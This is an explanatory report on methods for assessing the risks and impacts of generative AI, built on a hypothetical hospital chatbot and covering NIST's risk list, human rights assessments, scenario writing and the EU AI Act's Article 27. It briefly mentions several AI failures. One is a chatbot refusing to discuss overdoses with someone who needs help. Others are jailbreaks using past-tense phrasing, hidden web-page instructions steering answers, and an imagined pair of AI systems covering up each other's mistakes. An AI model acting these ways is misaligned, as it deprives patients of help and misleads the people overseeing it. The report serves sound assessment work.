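# Methods of risk and impact assessment for generative AI, and their standardisation

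## What a risk and impact assessment is, and what generative AI changes

A risk and impact assessment is a structured inquiry into how an AI system affects, or could affect, people and society. Assessors try to establish who could be harmed, how badly and how probably, and what the responsible organisation should do about it. Companies and public bodies carry out these assessments before they release or buy a system and, in principle, throughout its use. ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025), an international standard for such assessments, covers both benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or sound, is hard to assess because many methods were developed for systems with a single job, and a chatbot built on a large language model is not limited to one.

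An invented example helps explain the vocabulary. A public hospital in Sweden puts a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions in Swedish and Somali, such as how long to fast before an operation, whether a new tablet is safe to take with an old one, and which entrance to use. A small software company built the chatbot on a general-purpose model, which can serve many different uses and products, and pays a large AI developer for access to it. The hospital has stipulated that the chatbot must not diagnose anyone, but patients can still type in their symptoms. There is far less Somali than Swedish text online, so the model probably learned from much less Somali.

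### Harm, impact and risk

Suppose the chatbot gives a patient the wrong advice about taking a blood thinner before surgery, and the patient bleeds badly. That is a harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods, uses "harm" only for bad outcomes that have happened and "impact" for any effect, good or bad. If a Somali speaker gets a correct answer at two in the morning, when no interpreter is on duty, that is also an impact. "Risk" refers to bad outcomes that could still occur.

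The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm. The wrong advice about the blood thinner is a hazard even if the patient ignores it and rings the ward. Probability, or likelihood, is the chance that the hazard leads to harm. In human rights practice, severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how far it can be put right.

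Risk assessments also differ in whose risk they consider. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a technology company may take "risk" to mean risk to its reputation or finances. The hospital's lawyers could write a competent risk assessment of the chatbot that covers only lawsuits. An impact assessment, in the sense relevant here, examines how the chatbot could affect patients.

Sources differ on how risk assessment and impact assessment relate. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from a US think tank, treats them as related but separate. A risk assessment looks for threats, while an impact assessment also weighs benefits. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit consultancy that does this work for large technology companies, treats risk assessment as the part of impact assessment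 that covers effects that have not happened yet. BSR's usage is more convenient because, once the chatbot is running, the hospital has to consider past complaints and possible future harms together, and a single assessment can cover both.

### Assessment, evaluation and audit

People in the field use these three words almost interchangeably, and they name quite different activities.

An evaluation is an empirical test in which somebody chooses a harm, decides how to measure it, gathers data and judges the result. For the chatbot, that could mean asking it 500 questions about medicines in each of its two languages and having pharmacists mark the answers, which would give a percentage for each language.

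An audit is a check against criteria fixed in advance, so its result is close to a yes or a no. If the hospital's rules require a nurse to read a sample of conversations every week, an auditor checks the records to see whether anyone did. An auditor could also compare the pharmacists' percentages with a minimum score that the hospital had written into its contract.

An assessment is broader and more open-ended than an evaluation or an audit. The assessor doesn't start with a fixed list of criteria, because working out what could go wrong is part of the job. BSR describes assessments as usually advisory and often forward-looking, whereas audits are mostly retrospective and may carry legal weight. An assessment can draw on both evaluation results and audit findings.

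Some sources define these terms differently. The Bipartisan Policy Center defines an audit mainly by the fact that a third party does it. *Audit Cards* (2025) calls any systematic evaluation of a model by an organisation an audit, and reserves "evaluation" for the test within the audit. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) notes that social scientists have traditionally said "assessment", but uses "evaluation" to match computer scientists' usage.

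An audit is better defined as an assessment against a set of criteria than as an assessment by a third party, the definition that most often causes trouble. Hospitals have internal audit departments, and outside consultancies like BSR write assessments without a fixed standard. The criteria-based definition classifies both cases correctly and leaves "external review" as the name for any examination by outsiders. *Auditing of AI* (2024) warns that without a shared meaning, the claim that somebody has audited a system is hard to verify. If the software company tells the hospital that its chatbot passed an audit, the hospital should ask which criteria the audit used.

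### Two families of method

Technical methods gather evidence by testing or inspecting a model, a system or a dataset. They include evaluations, reviews of training data for errors and gaps, and fairness tests, which look for worse treatment of particular groups. BSR gives the example of an image generator that mostly draws men when asked for a doctor. Most red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, is also a technical method, although some of it needs no technical skill beyond typing difficult questions.

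Issue-based methods start from a concern, such as a human right or a group of people, and then examine how the system might affect it. A human rights assessment uses all internationally recognised human rights as its checklist. At the hospital, the right to privacy leads assessors to ask where patients' messages end up, and the right to non-discrimination leads them to ask whether Somali speakers get worse answers. Other issue-based methods start from a company's own AI principles or a ready-made list of harms.

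The two families have roughly opposite strengths and weaknesses. A test produces a number, but only for what somebody thought to test. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that model tests are far removed from real effects, because there is no impact to study until somebody builds the model into a system and people use it. If the chatbot gets 95% of the medication questions right, the score doesn't show whether patients act on the other 5% or check with a pharmacist first. Reasoning from rights considers the effects on patients more directly but seldom produces a number. BSR, which has an interest in promoting human rights assessments, concedes that calculating the probability of a risk can be impossible and that such assessments do not replace technical ones.

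Methods from either family can be used in a standalone assessment or be built into routine work. A standalone assessment is a separate study of one system or decision, often taking months of research and interviews. No organisation can carry one out for every new feature, so BSR would reserve in-depth assessments for new technologies, major decisions and high-risk uses. Everything else would get a lighter check within an existing process, with a rule for escalating worrying cases. The hospital might commission a full study before launch, then add four questions about patient safety to the form its IT department already fills in for software changes.

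### Where the practice came from

AI assessment borrowed most of its parts from older kinds of assessment. Since 1970, US environmental law has required federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the human environment before they go ahead, and to publish the result as an environmental impact statement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a comparable study of high-risk uses of personal data. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, say that companies should identify and address the harm they do to people. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report for the AI Now Institute, drew on all of these in a proposal for public agencies that use automated decision systems. An agency would do its own assessment of a system before acquiring it, tell the public,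 invite comments, let outside researchers study the system over time, and give people a way to challenge a poor assessment. The proposal differed from the data protection model mainly in its openness, since data protection rules don't require organisations to show their assessments to the public or to outside researchers. The report set modest expectations, noting that environmental impact statements had by no means solved environmental degradation, though they had made agencies more sensitive to it.

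### Why generative AI is harder to assess

Reisman and colleagues had in mind systems that scored defendants, directed police patrols or matched pupils to schools. Such systems take a known set of inputs and return a score or a ranking, which an assessor can compare with what happened afterwards. Generative AI departs from this pattern in several ways.

The most obvious change is that users can enter anything and the system can produce almost anything in reply. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) contrasts questions with one right answer, such as what year India became independent, with the many prompts that have a huge range of acceptable replies. "Is it normal to feel this tired after my operation?" belongs to the second group. No test set covers all the ways patients will phrase that question, and phrasing matters more than one would expect. Bengio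 and colleagues report that researchers got harmful requests past models' safety training by putting them in the past tense, and that safeguards can also fail in languages that are rare in the training data. Good test results in Swedish are therefore weak evidence of how well the hospital's system will work in Somali.

One model also serves many purposes. The hospital's model may also be used in a homework helper and a bank's help desk, and its developer cannot test for uses it doesn't know about. Blanket restrictions don't solve this well, because content that is harmful in one setting can be essential in another. Refusing to discuss overdoses might suit the homework helper but would stop a poisons hotline from doing its job. A fault in the model can appear in every product built on it, as Bengio and colleagues note.

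Developers also keep adjusting models after release, sometimes using feedback from live users, and small adjustments can have surprising effects. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed much the same. A hospital might request a friendlier tone for its chatbot. If the software company makes that change in the spring, the assessment from the previous autumn no longer describes the chatbot in use, and rerunning the old tests might not show the difference.

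Finally, the work is spread along a supply chain. BSR divides it into data suppliers, model developers, product developers ("downstream developers" in its terms), deployers and individual users. The organisations in the hospital's chain look like this:

| Role | In the hospital case | What it controls | What it often cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Firms and websites that supply text for training | What the dataset contains and how people label it | Which products the data ends up in |
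| Model developer | The large AI developer | Training, the model's built-in safeguards, the terms of release | Who relies on the model, and for what |
| Product developer | The small software company | Further training, filters, the design of the chatbot | How the model was trained, and what happens on the wards |
| Deployer | The hospital | Where the chatbot runs, for whom, and who supervises it | Which safeguards exist further up, and how to change them |

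One company can fill several of these roles; OpenAI fills all four for ChatGPT. Where the roles are separate, the organisations may have little contact beyond the sale, and the knowledge needed for a good assessment stays divided among them. The hospital is best placed to notice that the chatbot confuses two Somali words for pain, but is among the least able to fix the error.

The person at risk may also be someone other than the user. For example, a daughter may type her father's question into the chatbot and read him the reply.

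### The steps in order

Published methods divide the work differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute found five common components, BSR's method has seven steps, and ISO gives separate clauses to matters such as approval. The methods overlap a good deal, and the combined process is roughly as follows.

1. **Set the scope.** Decide what is under assessment (the model, the chatbot, or the chatbot in this hospital), who is responsible, and which uses are sensitive enough to need special treatment.
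2. **Gather information.** Collect what the developers will disclose and any existing test results, and talk to staff, patients or people who can speak for them.
3. **Find the possible harms and benefits.** Cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, which for the hospital includes patients who ask for a diagnosis.
4. **Rate the harms** by severity and likelihood, so that the worst get attention first.
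5. **Test.** Run evaluations, fairness tests or red teaming on the harms that matter most. Some teams test earlier and use the results to find harms in the first place.
6. **Combine the findings and decide what to do.** The options include not going ahead, or going ahead in Swedish only, which would create a fairness problem of its own.
7. **Record, approve and report.** Someone with the authority to stop the project signs the assessment, and the organisation decides how much of it to publish.
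8. **Monitor and reassess.** Watch what happens to real patients, and return to the earlier steps on a fixed date or when the system changes significantly.

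## Finding the harms to assess

Assessors can rate and test only the harms on their list. If nobody at the hospital thinks of the child who reads the chatbot's replies aloud to a parent, nobody will test whether a ten-year-old can understand them. Entries also need to be specific. "Bad medical advice" is hard to test, but a tester who reads "the Somali reply gives the wrong fasting time before an anaesthetic" knows what to ask the chatbot and what to check in its answer.

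Assessors draw up the list in four main ways, often in combination:

| Way of finding harms | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list of risks | The list and a description of the system | An example, or "not relevant", for each heading | Harms peculiar to the setting, and risks newer than the list |
| Human rights | The list of rights, plus research on the system and its users | A statement of how the system could affect each relevant right | Effects on society as a whole |
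| Scenario writing | Stories by users and other people whom the system could affect | Themes from the stories, with the stories as illustrations | The harms feared by people who cannot or will not take part |
| Brainstorming with AI help | A team's ideas and a language model's suggestions | A grouped list of benefits, risks and remedies | Specialist harms that nobody on the team understands |

### Starting from a published list

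The quickest way to find harms is to take an existing list and ask how each heading could apply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one for generative AI in July 2024, in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, also called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. The last column below applies the list's twelve headings to the hospital chatbot.

| NIST's heading | What it covers | Possible entry for the hospital |
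|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Probably none |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence | The chatbot invents a safe dose |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm or crime | A patient in despair gets a reply that makes things worse |
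| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data, and inferences about people | Symptoms that patients type in end up with the model developer |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models | Electricity for thousands of conversations a month |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups or languages; output that is too uniform | Somali answers contain more errors than Swedish ones |
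| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unwarranted distrust, emotional attachment | A patient believes the chatbot and doesn't ring the ward |
| Information integrity | False or misleading information, spread by accident or on purpose | A screenshot of a wrong answer circulates among patients |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself | Hidden instructions on a web page change the chatbot's answers |
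| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work, exposure of trade secrets | The chatbot reproduces a publisher's leaflet |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | Unlikely, since the chatbot produces only text |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts from suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace | The hospital can't find out what text the model learned from |

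In an afternoon, the assessor can find something to investigate under ten of the twelve headings. However, NIST names some risks after their outcome and others after their source. Confabulation, for example, is a fault in the output, and a poorly vetted supplier is one possible cause of it. The assessor still has to write down who could be hurt and how, because a patient who bleeds after an invented dose could appear under several headings, or under none if each team member assumes that a colleague has covered the case.

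Unequal performance raises another difficulty, because a harm can only be identified against a baseline. NIST limits its examples to cases in which people end up worse off than they would be without AI. By that standard, the chatbot's mediocre answers in Somali may do no harm at night, when patients would otherwise get no answer, but they would do harm during the day if patients used the chatbot instead of an interpreter.

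The list is also dated. NIST included only risks already supported by empirical evidence, and deliberately left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It cited research in which chatbots gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine, but newer models have since replaced the models tested. No heading covers a system that takes harmful actions by itself, which would matter if the hospital let the chatbot cancel appointments.

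NIST does not seem to have revised the profile, since its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still listed the July 2024 edition in mid-2026. But it is revising the parent document, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove that document's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If NIST made similar cuts to the profile, the headings on information integrity, environmental impacts and bias could shrink or disappear. Assessors would do well to keep all three whatever NIST decides.

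Other lists exist, including the categories of social impact that Irene Solaiman and colleagues published in 2023. The AI Risk Repository, a database from MIT, tries to bring such lists together. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) describes it as a continuously updated collection that draws on 65 earlier databases and frameworks. The study used the Repository's broad categories to help sort the risks people imagined for generative AI in legal disputes. The categories fitted well enough, but the narrower risks overlapped only partly with those in the Repository. Differences in wording may explain some of the mismatch, but even a very long list can miss the harms of a particular courtroom or hospital.

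### Walking through human rights

Assessors can also start from people's rights. To find harms, which is one stage of a full human rights assessment, BSR recommends going through the internationally recognised rights one by one and writing an impact statement for each, a sentence on how the system could affect that right. BSR's condensed list has 29 entries, ranging from freedom from slavery to the right to benefit from scientific advancement. Its sample statement for privacy, written for generative AI as a whole, is that a model's outputs may leak user data from the training set. BSR expects an assessment of a single product to be more precise. Assessors then drop the rights that have no plausible connection with the system.

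For the hospital chatbot, the statements might include these:

- Right to health: a patient follows wrong advice about a blood thinner and bleeds during surgery.
- Right to privacy: a husband who shares his wife's phone reads her questions about ending a pregnancy.
- Non-discrimination: Somali speakers get more wrong answers than Swedish speakers.
- Access to information: the chatbot refuses to discuss overdoses, even with a patient who has just taken too many tablets by mistake.
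- Freedom of religion: advice to take a tablet with lunch is no use to a patient who is fasting for Ramadan.
- Right to seek asylum: an asylum seeker avoids the chatbot for fear that the migration authorities will read the messages.
- Labour rights: the hospital cuts the interpreters' hours because the chatbot seems to do their job.
- Disability rights: a blind patient's screen reader cannot read the chat window.

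The wrong advice and the poor-quality Somali are on both lists. An assessor using only NIST's headings could easily miss several of the others. None of the twelve covers systems that withhold too much, so the assessor would have little reason to think of the overdose case. NIST mentions labour markets in its introduction but gives them no heading. The husband with the phone could go under data privacy, but NIST's account of that risk concentrates on training data and on what models reveal or infer, so most assessors would look at servers rather than the phone.

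The rights list also has gaps, because it covers what harm can damage but not what causes it. It would not lead a nurse or a lawyer to think of hidden instructions on a web page, or of a supplier who won't disclose the training data. BSR's advice to look for knock-on effects helps a little. In one of its examples, a chatbot reveals someone's personal data, a stranger publishes it, and the person it describes is then at risk of physical attack. Tracing such a chain back to a technical fault still requires someone who knows how the system works.

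### Are rights lists more complete?

BSR argues that assessors who start from human rights are less exposed to the biases of their own background, and less likely to overlook effects on people, than those who rely only on a ready-made list, on documented risks or on no starting point at all. Governments negotiated the human rights treaties over decades to address many kinds of injury, whereas the compilers of AI risk lists were mostly thinking about AI. The overdose and Ramadan examples show how an unfashionable right can prompt a useful question. However, BSR supports its claim by reasoning and does not compare the lists of harms that different starting points produce for the same system.

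The main objection to human rights assessment is that rights belong mostly to individuals, while some effects of generative AI are not effects on individuals. BSR concedes that such an assessment may fall short on higher-level effects on society, questions about the role of generative AI in general, and effects that do not concern people.

Suppose every hospital in Sweden builds its chatbot on the same model. A single fault could then produce the same wrong advice across the country on the same day, and doctors would have no chatbot built on a different model to compare it with. NIST calls this dependence "algorithmic monoculture". Each injured patient has a right to health, but assessing the harm patient by patient doesn't show why one shared fault is worse than fifty unrelated ones. NIST also warns that languages with few speakers could become harder to preserve if AI systems take over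 everyday situations where people would otherwise use those languages.

Rights lists do cover some harms to groups and societies. The right to take part in cultural life covers the loss of a language reasonably well, and BSR's list includes a healthy environment and the rights of Indigenous peoples. BSR also tells assessors to consider cumulative impacts, which build up over time. One picture of a male doctor does little damage, but millions of them might. Considering cumulative impacts still treats the effect on society as the sum of effects on individuals, so it works badly for something like public trust in hospitals, which can collapse even when most patients have come to no harm.

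BSR's claim seems to hold for effects on identifiable people, but not for all effects. The hospital could consider each of the rights first, then use NIST's headings to look for technical causes, and then ask what would happen if every other hospital did the same.

### Asking people to write scenarios

Both kinds of list rely on the people who fill them in to imagine the harms. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, see this as a question of power, because the organisation that runs an assessment decides which effects to examine and which values prevail when they conflict. They note that the EU's AI Act and its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, leave the search for "reasonably foreseeable risks" largely to technology providers. A provider has an incentive to find the risks that least disrupt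 its business.

Most assessments draw on academic literature, company reports or expert judgement, but even well-meaning experts can fail to recognise harms outside their own experience. The hospital's pharmacists know blood thinners well, but perhaps none has had to ask a teenage son to translate a question about a miscarriage. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger also object that assessors favour harms that are easy to count, and that a duty to look for foreseeable risks does little to uncover unfamiliar ones.

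Their alternative is to have people write short stories about the technology's future effects. Organisers explain to participants what the technology can and cannot do, how it is likely to develop, and what makes a good story. Each participant writes alone and then reflects on the story, for example by suggesting how somebody could have prevented the harm. Researchers sort the stories into themes and can count how often each theme occurs, while keeping quotations to preserve context.

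Kieslich and colleagues used the method to study legal disputes. In spring 2025 they recruited 100 people through an online survey platform, with 25 citizens and 25 legal professionals in each of the EU and the US. Each participant wrote a story, set five years ahead, about generative AI in a legal conflict. Participants had to spend at least 25 minutes on the draft and promise not to use a language model. The researchers ran every story through a detector for AI-written text and asked the writers of suspicious stories to admit it if they had used one. They replaced the 19 people who withdrew their stories.

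Errors by the AI were the most common worry in all four groups. In each region, six of the 25 legal professionals described AI that manages cases inside a law firm, but no citizens did. Citizens, especially in the EU, wrote more about the loss of human contact. EU legal professionals mentioned risks 30 times and US legal professionals 21 times, when each broad category is counted once per story. With 25 stories in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers treat them only as trends.

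The details of the stories are more useful than the totals. One US legal professional imagined a paralegal who relies on software to translate and summarise an asylum seeker's statement. The summary plays down what happened to the woman, the paralegal doesn't notice what is missing, and the authorities refuse asylum. NIST's headings would cover this as confabulation or over-reliance, but the story also gives assessors a sequence of events to look for, in which software translates and then shortens a statement and a busy reader never checks the original. The hospital could test for this if nurses ever read Swedish summaries of Somali conversations. An EU legal professional imagined two AI systems covering up each other's mistakes, a scenario that few people working from a checklist would have written down.

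The method takes money to pay participants and time to analyse what they write, and the instructions can steer everyone towards the same concerns. The people most at risk may also be the hardest to include. Participants in the legal study could write in their own language but needed good English to join, which would exclude many of the patients for whom the hospital wants a Somali chatbot. The hospital would probably have to let them tell their stories aloud. Kieslich and colleagues also did not compare the stories with an expert team's list for the same system, so their study doesn't measure how many harms the experts would have missed.

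### Brainstorming with help from AI

A language model can list a page of possible harms in seconds and at almost no cost, but it is less clear whether this improves a team's own list. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested this in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They held five in-person workshops with 28 people to design an AI assistant for a shared digital whiteboard, then ten more with 54 people to evaluate it.

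Six of the ten teams assessed a chatbot companion for emotional support, and four assessed a system that monitors kidney patients and helps to allocate transplants. Half the teams in each case had the assistant. The researchers also varied the way of brainstorming. In a "futures wheel", the team puts the technology at the centre and keeps asking what would happen next. In "empathy mapping", it picks a person and works out what that person would see, hear, think and feel. A third arrangement, used only for the companion, was a blank board, and it did clearly worse than the two structured methods. The teams produced these numbers of ideas:

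| | Companion, with AI | Companion, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Remedies | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Govers and colleagues report that teams with AI had 48% more ideas about the companion, which matches the totals. They report 22% more for the kidney system, but their own counts give 41%. The risks row is the relevant one for finding harms, and it shows much smaller gains of 20% for the companion and about 10% for the kidney system.

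Five raters scored each idea. For the companion, they rated the risks from AI-assisted teams as more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5), more likely and more severe, but no more original. For the kidney system, the risk scores hardly differed, except that the risks from AI-assisted teams were rated more specific to the system.

These results are encouraging, but they come from only three teams on each side of the comparison for the companion and two on each side for the kidney system, so one unusually well-informed participant could account for much of a difference. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and were poorly qualified to judge whether a transplant risk is plausible. On the other hand, the assistant ran on GPT-4.1, and the much stronger models of late 2026 might do better on the kidney case.

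The researchers also noticed that people's own ideas dealt more with long-term effects and whole systems, while the AI's ideas were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. If that pattern holds, AI will help least with finding the societal effects that lists of rights already cover poorly.

People who assessed the companion with AI help also felt less anxious about it afterwards, and more comfortable recommending it to a friend, than people who worked without AI help. Govers and colleagues count this as an improvement, but it might equally mean that the assistant had reassured people about a product they were supposed to be examining for risks.

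An early version of the assistant offered ideas unprompted, and one participant called it "patronising". The final version waited for a request, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. Teams mostly used it when they got stuck or ran short of time, and they liked that it could sort notes into groups and find real incidents related to a risk. The researchers therefore recommend hints at the beginning and fuller help later. At the hospital, nurses, interpreters and patients would write their own list before anyone opened the assistant. They would also leave enough time to argue with its suggestions, since one participant in the study admitted that under time pressure the team had become "less critical of what the tool said".

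## Methods that start from rights and social concerns

Issue-based methods add to a list of possible harms a procedure for working out which patients the hospital should consult, which harm it should deal with first, and who along the supply chain can fix it. The best-documented of these methods is the human rights assessment, which large companies have used for several years. From December 2027, EU law will require some organisations to carry out a related exercise, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

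### A human rights assessment, step by step

BSR accepts different ways of carrying out a human rights assessment, provided that assessors consider all human rights, put the most severe impacts first, pay special attention to vulnerable groups, and consult the people at risk or others who can speak for them. Its consultants usually work in seven steps, and BSR's assessment of the generative AI value chain is an example of what these steps produce.

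1. **Define the scope.** The subject can be a model, a feature, a market, a customer or a decision to publish research. In the value chain study, BSR included firms that supply training data but left out suppliers of hardware and infrastructure. Harms to workers in chip factories therefore fell largely outside it.
2. **Secure buy-in.** Assessors explain the exercise to everyone who will have to give interviews, comment on drafts or act on the results. For the hospital, that includes the small software company, which might otherwise first hear of the assessment when it receives a list of demands.
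3. **Gather information.** Assessors read academic research, press reports, documents on how the product works and the results of any technical tests. BSR drew partly on unpublished assessments of generative AI products that it had done over the previous two years, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence.
4. **Talk to people.** Assessors interview staff, outside experts, civil society groups and, where possible, the people at risk. For the value chain, BSR interviewed people from industry at every point of the chain, as well as researchers and civil society organisations.
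5. **Identify the impacts.** Besides going through the list of rights, assessors look for harm that has already happened if the system is running. BSR sorted the main risks of generative AI into six groups: equality and non-discrimination; access to information; privacy; economic, social and cultural rights; bodily integrity; and freedom of thought and opinion.
6. **Assess and prioritise.** Severity and likelihood together make up what BSR calls "salience". A biotech company that uses generative AI to discover drugs could affect many rights, but it would begin with the right to health if the possible damage there was worst.
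7. **Decide what to do.** The answer depends on "attribution", meaning how the organisation is involved in the harm, and "leverage", meaning its power to do something about it.

Consultation is probably the hardest part to do well. BSR concedes that reaching users directly is difficult, and suggests using a company's existing user research, or working through outside partners for groups such as children. It also lists four reasons people may be vulnerable: laws that treat them worse, social customs that marginalise them, circumstances such as poverty or disability, and a need to stay hidden. All four could apply to a Somali speaker living in Sweden without a residence permit, who would be very unlikely to accept a public hospital's invitation to a focus group. The hospital might reach such patients through a charity they already trust, and BSR accepts this kind of representative. A charity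 worker can explain what the patients fear, but may not know how they would phrase a question about blood thinners.

Generative AI's long supply chain makes attribution and leverage difficult. In BSR's example, stopping a chatbot from producing hate speech may require new filters in the application, more training of the underlying model and a cleaner dataset, and a different company may be responsible for each. The hospital faces the same problem with its chatbot's errors in Somali. It offers the chatbot to patients, so it is involved in any harm, but its only contract is with the software company. It could write a deadline for corrections into that contract, pay for more interpreters, or switch off the Somali version until the answers improve.

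BSR recommends that when a patient has been harmed and several companies must cooperate to remedy the harm, one of them act as the single point of contact. Otherwise each company can blame the next one in the chain.

### Benefits and limits

BSR's best argument for the method, apart from the completeness of its lists, is that it gives people somewhere to start. Staff responsible for AI at technology companies have told BSR that they face too many possible impacts to know which to tackle. Ranking the impacts by severity and likelihood justifies dealing with a fatal error before an irritating one, though it doesn't shorten the list. The method also rests on international guidelines that companies didn't write, and a company can't remove a right from a treaty nearly as easily as it can narrow its own definition of harm.

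Parts of the method are also useful in technical work. BSR suggests that red teamers could start from the right to seek asylum, ask a model about asylum procedures and check for misleading answers. It reports that red teaming of generative AI has relied mainly on technical experts from Western countries, who may not think of such questions.

Besides being weak on effects on society, the method is hard to time, because some risks become clear only once a product has taken shape, and BSR warns that changes are harder to make by then. The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. The severity of a given fault in a general-purpose chatbot varies so much with the setting that BSR recommends rating it only roughly. BSR also advises assessors not to let numbers override their professional opinion. This advice is sensible, but it means two competent consultants could rank the hospital's risks differently,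 and a reader would struggle to tell which was right.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act

Article 27 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*) makes part of this practice a legal duty for certain deployers, who must do the assessment before they first use the system.

The duty applies when a public body, or a private organisation that provides public services, uses AI for a purpose in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and asylum. It also applies to any deployer, including an ordinary company, that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

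Suppose the hospital buys a second system, a language model that reads what emergency patients type about their symptoms on arrival and suggests whom a nurse should see first. Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, so the hospital would have to produce an assessment with six elements:

| What Article 27 requires | Possible entry for the triage system |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | Patients type their symptoms at the desk, before a nurse examines them |
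| The period and frequency of use | Every arrival, day and night, for two years |
| The people and groups whom the use is likely to affect | All emergency patients, including children and people who write little Swedish |
| The specific risks of harm to them, given what the provider has disclosed | The model misreads a Somali description of chest pain and the patient waits too long |
| Human oversight | A nurse checks each suggestion and can overrule it |
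| Measures if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A named doctor can switch the system off; patients can complain at the desk |

Article 27 requires a less thorough assessment than BSR's. It doesn't list rights to work through or oblige the deployer to consult patients or rank the risks. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. This would save ten hospitals with the same triage system a lot of work, but the provider is unlikely to know about local conditions, such as one hospital having no Somali-speaking nurse at weekends.

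The deployer must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, but Article 27 doesn't require it to publish them. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) reports that civil rights organisations and other experts are concerned about the lack of a publication requirement, the duty's narrow scope, and the vague rules on public and expert input. They fear that the assessment will feed a "tick box culture". ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wanted the Commission to require assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights, and to make clear that the assessment's main purpose is to prevent violations.

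On 16 November 2026, the European Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will use for the fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The form's questions follow the six elements, and a draft explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's own obligations. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the form on one of their own systems. The final version will be compulsory and will also be available as an online tool.

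The consultation and the notice partly meet two of ENNHRI's other requests, for public involvement in the template and for accompanying guidance. But a template that follows Article 27 closely will have the same omissions. For example, a hospital could describe its triage system accurately under all six headings without consulting any patients.

### Which uses of generative AI Article 27 reaches

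The duty attaches to particular uses, so a general-purpose model can fall inside or outside it depending on who does what with it:

| Use of a language model | FRIA required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public hospital answers patients' questions about fasting and entrances | No | The use is not in Annex III |
| A public hospital sorts emergency patients by urgency | Yes | Annex III use, public body |
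| A public university marks exams | Yes | Annex III use, public body |
| A clothing retailer ranks job applicants | No | Annex III use, but a private company with no public service |
| A bank judges whether applicants can repay a loan | Yes | Creditworthiness, which covers all deployers |
| A company offers lonely people a text-based companion | No | The use is not in Annex III |

The hospital's original chatbot, in the first row, could give hundreds of patients the wrong advice about their medicines without triggering the duty, because nobody uses it to make decisions about them. Annex III mostly covers systems that score, sort or select people, whereas much of the harm from generative AI comes through conversation.

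Article 27 also leaves a gap for medical devices. An AI system can count as high-risk because it appears in Annex III or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, but Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only for Annex III systems. A public hospital can therefore use a scanner's AI component to look for tumours without a FRIA if the component is high-risk solely because of product safety law.

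Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or "a preparatory task". Generative AI is often sold for work that fits this description, such as summarising, translating and drafting. A benefits office might use a language model to summarise applications before an official decides on them. The provider could call that preparatory, but if the summary leaves out an applicant's disability, the official may never learn of it.

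In interviews for FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people who described the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. FRA wants the Commission to interpret the exception narrowly, and to delete some of its conditions if providers apply them too broadly.

Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that a public authority's decision to carry out a broader assessment than Article 27 requires, or not to use AI at all, falls outside the scope of EU law. On this view, an AI provider that loses business couldn't challenge the decision on internal market grounds. If courts accept this argument, the Swedish hospital could safely refuse to buy any chatbot that has not had a full rights assessment.

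### Why a data protection assessment doesn't do the job

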